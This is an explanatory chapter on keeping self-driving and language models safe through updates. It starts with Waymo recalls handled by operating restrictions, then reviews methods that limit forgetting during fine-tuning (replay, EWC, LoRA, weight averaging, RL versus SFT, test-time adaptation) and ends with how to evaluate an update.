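When a car is moving at speed, there is no time for a person to review an alarm. Its operator can instead keep it out of conditions it handles badly. Waymo had relied on a software update in its school-bus recall, but twice in 2026 it also limited where or when its vehicles could drive.

NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026) describes a recall of 3,791 Waymo vehicles that might slow down and then drive into standing water on a faster road. By 20 April, Waymo had tightened its weather limits and updated the maps on all of them. It was still developing a permanent remedy when the regulator acknowledged the recall on 11 May. The tighter limits could reduce the risk before Waymo had taught the vehicles to handle flooded roads.

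The other problem concerned freeway construction zones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six events in Phoenix in April in which vehicles drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the vehicles' response to closures. On 18 May, seven vehicles in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again until it had found and addressed the causes. On 8 June, it decided to recall 3,871 vehicles.

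The report does not establish whether the Bay Area vehicles had received the April improvements, so the May events do not prove that the improvements had failed. They do show the risk of lifting a restriction, or limiting it to one area, before the cause is clear. According to the report, the vehicles may have failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. An OOD detector might help with the failure to recognise the zone, but a vehicle can prioritise the wrong hazard even when everything it sees is familiar.

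Restrictions share a drawback with abstention, since a weather limit also cancels trips that would have been safe. They work best when the operator can identify the dangerous condition in advance, from a forecast or a schedule of roadworks. If a water main bursts on a dry day, the weather limit does not apply, and the vehicle has to recognise the flooded road by itself.

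## How can a network learn new data without losing the old?

A weather limit can keep a self-driving car off flooded roads while its developers train it to recognise them. But fine-tuning only on the new data might make the car worse on dry roads. To prevent this, developers can include old inputs in the training data or limit how much the network's weights, features or outputs change.

The earlier two-weight network shows how several of these methods work. Its starting weights (1, 0) fit the old input A = (1, 0), whose target is 1. The new input B = (0.6, 0.8) has a target of −1. Training only on B lowers the output on A to 0.04, even though the weights (1, −2) would fit both inputs.

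### Replaying old examples

Replay mixes old examples into the new training data, so that the loss includes errors on them again. Suppose A and B each make up half of the loss. At first the network has no error on A, so only B's gradient changes the weights, and it lowers both. As the output on A falls, A's gradient starts to push the first weight back up. With small steps, the output on A reaches a minimum of about 0.62, where the two gradients for the first weight cancel. The second weight, which doesn't affect A, keeps falling. This reduces the error on B and weakens B's gradient on the first weight, so the first weight rises again until both outputs reach their targets.

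With a smaller share of old data, the weights still reach the same final values, but the network does worse on the old data during training. If A makes up 1% of the loss, the output on A first drops to about 0.07, then recovers about 30 times more slowly. If a developer stopped training early, most of that drop would remain.

Language models seem to need less replay than this example suggests, probably because old and new gradients overlap less in a large network. Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, fine-tuned models with 41 million to 1.27 billion weights on 12 kinds of text. They found that 1% of the original training data in the mixture was enough to prevent forgetting, which they measured with the formula

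increase in loss on old data ≈ a · D^β / [(1 + b·p) · N]^α + e

where D is the number of new tokens, N the number of weights and p the share of old data. The other constants depend on the kind of text. In this formula, replay has the same effect as a larger model. For scientific papers b is 544, so a share of 1% works like a model 6.4 times as large and cuts the first term to about a quarter. It cuts the term to about a half for Wikipedia articles and to less than a twentieth for mathematics exercises, which differ more from the original data.

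If the old data are unavailable, a language model can write a substitute. Marek and colleagues sampled text from a model before fine-tuning it, then penalised changes in its predictions on that text:

loss = loss on new data + λ · KL(old predictions ‖ new predictions)

They tested this on a small Llama model that was learning Verilog, a language for designing chips. The penalty almost eliminated forgetting, both with the model's own text and with text from another model's training data. But replacing the penalty with ordinary next-word training on the other model's data made the Llama model forget more than it did with no replay at all. They suggest that the model then had a second unfamiliar source to learn. The penalty avoids this because it penalizes only changes in the model's predictions, though it requires running the old model on the replay text.

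Recent projects use much larger shares of replay than 1%. *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (Drayson, 2026) describes a 120-billion-weight model fine-tuned to use Welsh, follow British customs and operate a computer terminal. About 22% of the training examples were replay, some from the base model's original training data and some generated by the base model. The score on a Welsh general-knowledge test rose from 56.0% to 61.3%, while the score on school mathematics stayed at about 94%.

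Drayson did not train the large model without replay, so this result doesn't show how much replay contributed. In trials with a four-billion-weight model, the instruction-following score was 88.2% with self-generated replay and 86.1% without it, compared with 88.7% originally. Mathematics scores stayed about four points below their original level with or without replay. Drayson changed other settings between trials, so these differences may have other causes.

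### Protecting the weights that matter

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, uses the old data only once, to estimate how important each weight is. It then adds a penalty to the loss on new data:

loss = loss on new data + (λ/2) · [F_1 (w_1 − w_1*)² + F_2 (w_2 − w_2*)² + …]

Here w_i* is the old value of weight i, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. F_i is the weight's importance, the average squared gradient of the log probability of the network's outputs on old inputs.

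In the two-weight network, the output on A depends only on the first weight, so the first weight has importance 1 and the second has importance 0. The penalty holds the first weight near 1 and leaves the second free, so training on B alone ends at (1, −2). A plain L2 penalty treats all weight changes alike, so the weights move along the same line as in ordinary fine-tuning and only stop earlier, which means that less error on A comes with more error on B.

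EWC works perfectly here because A uses a single weight. If an old output depended on the sum of two weights, raising one and lowering the other equally would leave the output unchanged, but EWC would penalise both changes. EWC also calculates the importances near the old weights, so they can be inaccurate once training has moved the weights far away.

### Taking smaller steps

A low learning rate needs no old data, but it can make training slow or leave the new task half learned. Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, propose lowering the rate only when the loss is high. Their method, FINCH, rests on an upper limit for the damage in a single step. The log probability of an old answer can change by at most roughly the learning rate times the size of the gradient, and the gradient is at most proportional to the square root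 of the loss. For a learning rate η and a loss L on the current batch, this gives

increase in old loss ≤ C₁ · η · √L + C₂ · η² · L

FINCH therefore sets η in proportion to 1/√L, which keeps the limit about the same at every step. If the loss falls from 4 to 0.25 during training, the learning rate rises fourfold. In practice, the method uses a running average of the loss and caps the rate.

The limit describes the worst case, and actual forgetting may be far below it. It also applies to each step separately, so the limit on total forgetting grows with the number of steps. The case for FINCH therefore depends mostly on its experimental results.

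### Restricting updates with LoRA

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weight matrix W₀ and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it:

W = W₀ + γ · A · B

where γ is a fixed scale. If W₀ has 4,096 rows and columns and the thin matrices have a width, or rank, of 16, LoRA trains 131,072 numbers instead of about 16.8 million. This saves a lot of memory. It also limits the change to 16 directions, though not the size of the change along them.

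*LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning, which updates every weight, on Llama 2 7B. After training on 20 billion tokens of computer code, the LoRA model averaged 61.7% on three tests of older abilities, and the fully fine-tuned model averaged 54.5%. But the LoRA model solved only 22.4% of new programming problems, while the fully fine-tuned model solved 26.3%. When the training data was questions and answers about code instead, LoRA with a rank of 256 learned as much as full fine-tuning and forgot less. On mathematical web text, both methods forgot similarly little, and full fine-tuning learned much more.

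LoRA's advantage also depends on its settings. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, found that LoRA usually forgot less than full fine-tuning, even when both did equally well on the new task, but forgot more with some choices of learning rate and scale. They attribute this forgetting to "intruder dimensions", which are strong new directions in a weight matrix that resemble none of the original ones. Full fine-tuning mostly adjusted existing directions. When the researchers shrank the intruder dimensions after training, the models recovered much of what they had forgotten and lost little performance on the new task. This is good evidence that the intruder dimensions caused the forgetting.

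Developers can combine LoRA with a weight penalty. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) estimates how sensitive performance on old data is to each weight, much as EWC does. It reports about four percentage points less forgetting than with LoRA alone. Stronger penalties reduced forgetting further but also slowed or reduced learning.

### Keeping good features intact

Fine-tuning can also spoil features that would have worked on unfamiliar inputs. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) explains this with linear networks. Suppose the correct output is x₁ + x₂, and a pretrained network already computes the feature h = x₁ + x₂. A new output layer multiplies h by a weight v, which starts at zero. In the fine-tuning data, x₂ is always zero.

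If training changes only v, v rises to 1 and the network is correct on every input. If training changes all the weights, v and the feature's weight on x₁ grow together until their product is 1. With small steps, v stops at about 0.79 and the weight on x₁ at about 1.27. The weight on x₂ gets no gradient and stays at 1, so the network outputs x₁ + 0.79x₂. This output is correct on the fine-tuning data but 21% too low on an input that varies only in x₂.

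The remedy is to train the output layer first and then all the weights. In the example, the first stage leaves no error, so the second doesn't change the weights. Kumar and colleagues tested this on ten pairs of image collections. In each pair, one collection was similar to the fine-tuning data and the other was shifted away from it.

| Training method | Familiar images | Shifted images |
|---|---|---|
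| All weights at once | 85% | 59% |
| Output layer only | 83% | 66% |
| Output layer first, then all weights | 86% | 69% |

The first stage adds little compute, so the combination takes about as much as ordinary fine-tuning. Its benefit depends on good pretrained features. When the features were weaker or the shift was small, full fine-tuning could do better on shifted images than training the output layer alone.

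Retraining only the last layer can also reduce reliance on a shortcut. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson showed in 2022 that networks that rely heavily on a shortcut often still compute useful features for the real cue. They froze those features and fitted a new last layer to a small dataset balanced so that the shortcut did not predict the label. This matched or beat methods that need much more computation on standard tests of shortcut reliance.

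For the cow and camel classifier, a balanced set would contain as many cows on sand as on grass. The retrained layer would then use the animal's shape instead of the background, but would lose some accuracy on data from the original source. The method fails if the features don't contain the real cue, and it requires enough examples of the rare combinations.

### Averaging the old and new weights

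Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, fine-tune a network as usual and then average its weights with the original ones:

final weights = (1 − α) · old weights + α · new weights

"Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models" calls this method WiSE-FT and recommends α = 0.5 if nothing better is known. In the two-weight example, averaging the weights (1, 0) and (0.04, −1.28) gives (0.52, −0.64), so the output is 0.52 on A and −0.20 on B. Neither output matches its target, but both have the right sign, which is enough if the network only has to separate two classes.

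Averaging a network's weights from before and after fine-tuning can work because one network started from the other, and accuracy often stays high along the straight line between them. Averaging two unrelated deep networks usually gives a useless one. Wortsman and colleagues tested averaging on a CLIP model and six natural shifts, including new camera locations and satellite images from other regions. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, it raised accuracy on shifted images by 1.7 to 23.2 percentage points and lowered accuracy on images from the fine-tuning source by at most 0.3 points. The method needs only a saved copy of the old weights, and the final network is no slower.

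### Two comparisons of the methods

Prashant and colleagues taught two language models facts about invented authors, then measured the average change on four tests of older abilities.

| Method | Qwen3-4B, new facts | Qwen3-4B, old abilities | Llama-3-8B, new facts | Llama-3-8B, old abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 53.5% | 0 | 52.8% | 0 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 83.5% | −9.6 | 83.3% | −9.0 |
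| Fixed low learning rate | 65.8% | −1.5 | 69.5% | −1.4 |
| Plain L2 penalty | 83.5% | −5.4 | 82.8% | −6.4 |
| LoRA | 82.3% | −7.4 | 82.0% | −5.3 |
| WiSE-FT | 82.5% | −15.7 | 80.8% | −20.2 |
| FINCH | 83.3% | +0.1 | 84.3% | −1.2 |

FINCH learned as much as ordinary fine-tuning and forgot far less. But the table probably understates how well the other methods can do, because the researchers chose each one's settings by its score on the new facts alone. This favours aggressive training, which may also be why averaging did worse than ordinary fine-tuning. Another possible reason is that accuracy dipped along the line between the old and new weights. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) found that averaging did improve results on mathematics problems when a model could make several attempts.

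The second comparison cast doubt on both replay and LoRA. Abonizio, Lopes and colleagues trained a 14-billion-weight Qwen model on Brazil's official clinical guidelines in *Teaching LLMs Brazilian Healthcare* (2026). Other language models first rewrote the guidelines as articles, paraphrases, and questions and answers. For replay, the team mixed in an equal amount of mostly English web text. The last column averages five other tests, four of them in Portuguese.

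| Training text | Method | Questions on guidelines | Other tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original model | 27.9% | 68.8% |
| From one model | Full fine-tuning | 66.3% | 66.9% |
| From one model | Full fine-tuning with replay | 65.6% | 67.4% |
| From one model | LoRA | 65.2% | 62.8% |
| From four models | Full fine-tuning | 86.3% | 64.1% |
| From four models | Full fine-tuning with replay | 80.0% | 64.3% |
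| From four models | LoRA | 77.1% | 61.1% |

Full fine-tuning lowered scores on the other tests by 1.9 to 4.7 points. Replay recovered at most half a point, and LoRA learned less and forgot more.

Replay seems to protect mainly the abilities that the replayed examples exercise, so its content can matter more than its share of the training data. This would help reconcile the replay result with earlier studies. Bethune and colleagues replayed the original training data and measured the loss on similar data. Abonizio and colleagues replayed English web text in place of data they didn't have, then tested Portuguese medicine, university entrance questions and the ability to follow instructions. Web text provides little practice in any of these. They also used next-word training, the form of replay that backfired with substitute data in Marek and colleagues' experiment. Jupiter-N's replay, by contrast,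 included instructions and answers.

Abonizio and colleagues suggest that intruder dimensions may explain why LoRA forgot more than full fine-tuning. The largest gap was in instruction-following, where LoRA lost 11 to 14 points and full fine-tuning lost 4 to 10. But they did not measure intruder dimensions, and they report no search over LoRA's settings. Shuttleworth and colleagues found that changing those settings can reverse the ranking of the two methods. Marek and colleagues also found that LoRA learned less and forgot more when a small model switched from training on general text to training on mathematics. LoRA is a good way to save memory, but these results suggest that it does not reliably prevent forgetting.

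The study also tested letting the original model look up passages from the guidelines, without changing its weights. With lookup, the model answered 86.7% of the open questions and 87.9% of the true-or-false questions correctly, compared with 85.4% and 83.9% for the best trained model without lookup. Lookup cannot cause forgetting because the weights stay the same, but it requires a searchable source whenever the model is used.

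### Does reinforcement learning forget less?

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a language model to reproduce given answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found that RL preserved more old abilities than SFT at the same level of performance on new tasks. They tested a three-billion-weight language model on mathematics, science and tool use, and a robot model on picking up a can.

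Their explanation is that RL finds a solution close to what the model already does. They measured the distance as the KL divergence between the old and new models' outputs on the new task. This distance accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image experiment, whichever training method they used, and 71% in language models.

The image experiment also showed that RL is not essential for reducing forgetting. The network had to name any even digit when shown an even one, and any odd digit when shown an odd one. Suppose it sees a 4 and gives 70% to "4", 20% to "8" and 10% to "7". The correct solution closest to this output drops "7" and keeps the other two in proportion. A training label of "2" would be just as correct but would require a much bigger change. SFT on the closest correct labels caused even less forgetting than RL.

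Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, likewise attribute reduced forgetting to training on the model's own answers. SFT on correct answers that the model had written before training still caused forgetting, but having the model write new ones at the start of each pass through the data reduced it substantially. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) also found that the source of the answers matters, since demonstrations from a Qwen model caused broader forgetting in a Gemma model than in another Qwen model. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) shows in a simplified classifier that even correct answers can cause forgetting if they also teach a new style.

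*Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (Joshi, Srebro and Malach, 2026) repeated experiments from this line of work with lower learning rates and smaller batches, and found that much of the gap came from the training settings. On tool use, one such SFT run scored 1.03 points lower on the new task than the most aggressive run but kept 9.27 points more of the older abilities. In one case where Chen and colleagues had found severe forgetting, SFT with gentler settings matched RL on the new task and lost almost none of the older abilities. Chen and colleagues had also tried a lower learning rate, but their model learned too little. The smaller batches may explain the difference, since they allow more training steps in the same number of passes over the data.

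Joshi and colleagues then compared SFT with self-distillation, which also trains a model on its own answers but guides it with a copy that is given the correct answer. They chose each method's settings by the sum of its gains on the new task and its losses on old ones. On science questions, SFT gained 34.6 points and lost 1.4, while self-distillation gained 37.0 and lost 3.2. Self-distillation was clearly better on bar-exam questions, where it gained 26.7 points and lost 5.4, while SFT gained 23.3 and lost 9.9. SFT therefore does not have to cause severe forgetting, though training on a model's own answers still has an advantage on some tasks, and good settings for it were easier to find.

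RL after SFT can also recover some of the lost accuracy. Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025), in *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, trained models on a card game in which jacks, queens and kings all count as 10, then tested them with values of 11, 12 and 13. Accuracy under the test rule peaked early in SFT and then fell, while accuracy under the training rule kept rising. A seven-billion-weight Qwen model trained on general reasoning showed a similar pattern. Its average on six other tests fell from 55.3% at the early peak to 51.1% at the end of SFT, and RL raised it to 54.6%. Stopping SFT at the peak would have given a slightly higher average, but the ordinary training and test losses did not show where the peak was.

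In the card game, RL helped only if it started when the model already solved roughly 40% to 80% of the training problems. If nearly all answers are wrong, or nearly all right, rewards provide little training signal. This also limits RL as a way to teach new facts. In the Brazilian study, RL alone raised accuracy on open questions only from 27.9% to 29.4%, while training on the rewritten guidelines raised it to as much as 86.3%.

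### Adapting to inputs without labels

All these methods need labelled examples, new text or a way to reward answers. Test-time adaptation uses only the unlabelled inputs that arrive during use. *Tent* (Dequan Wang, Evan Shelhamer and colleagues, 2021) recomputes the normalisation statistics from each incoming batch, then adjusts the scale and shift of the normalised values to lower the entropy of the network's predictions, which makes them more confident. All other weights stay fixed. This reduced errors on corrupted ImageNet photographs.

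Lowering the entropy of a network's predictions makes the wrong ones more confident along with the right ones, so low entropy does not imply accuracy. For two classes, let z be the first class's logit minus the second's, and let p be the first class's probability. The entropy changes with z at the rate −z · p(1 − p), so each step that lowers the entropy increases z if it is positive and decreases it if it is negative.

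Suppose the first class leads the second by 1, 1, 1 and −1 on four images, and the only adjustable weight adds the same number to all four leads. Minimizing entropy raises that number because the first three images together outweigh the fourth. Once it passes 1, the network puts all four images in the first class, and further steps make it more confident. A network that gives every input the same label with certainty has an entropy of zero, the best possible value. In 2023, Niu and colleagues reported collapses of this kind when batches were small, mixed several shifts or contained mostly one class. Developers can reduce the risk by skipping uncertain inputs and regularly restoring the original weights.

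### Testing an update

With any of these methods, a developer should test the old and new networks on the same four sets of inputs. Suppose an update with 1,000 photographs of snowy roads gives these results.

| Test images | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Dry roads (old inputs) | 95% | 94% |
| The snow photographs used for training | 60% | 99% |
| New snow photographs from other days and towns | 60% | 75% |
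| Fog (a different shift) | 70% | 66% |

The network has learned something general about snow, but the gap between 99% and 75% shows that it has also memorised many of its training photographs. The fog result suggests that the update damaged features that had helped with other kinds of poor visibility.

If the test has 2,000 images, the one-point drop on dry roads is a net loss of 20 images. The updated network may get 60 images wrong that it used to get right, while correcting 40 earlier mistakes. The developer can inspect those 60 for a common cause. The uncertainty in the net change is about √(60 + 40) = 10 images, so a drop of 20 is unlikely to be chance. Results can also differ between random seeds, so the developer should repeat the update with different seeds if possible.

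For language models, the choice of old tests matters as much as their number. Joshi and colleagues found most of the forgetting in tasks where the model had to write an answer, such as code or mathematics, and much less in multiple-choice tests. The size of the weight changes and the loss on the new task did not predict which runs would forget badly. Shenfeld and colleagues' KL measure might do better, as it needs only inputs from the new task, but it cannot identify which abilities have declined.

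Joshi and colleagues recommend using the old tests to choose the settings as well as to check the final model. One of their rules is to pick the run with the largest gain on the new task among those that lose no more than a fixed amount on the old ones. Choosing the settings may not require running every old test. For Qwen2.5-7B, three of their nine, covering general knowledge, mathematics and refusals of harmful requests, led to the same choices as all nine. The final check still needs inputs that were not used to choose the settings.
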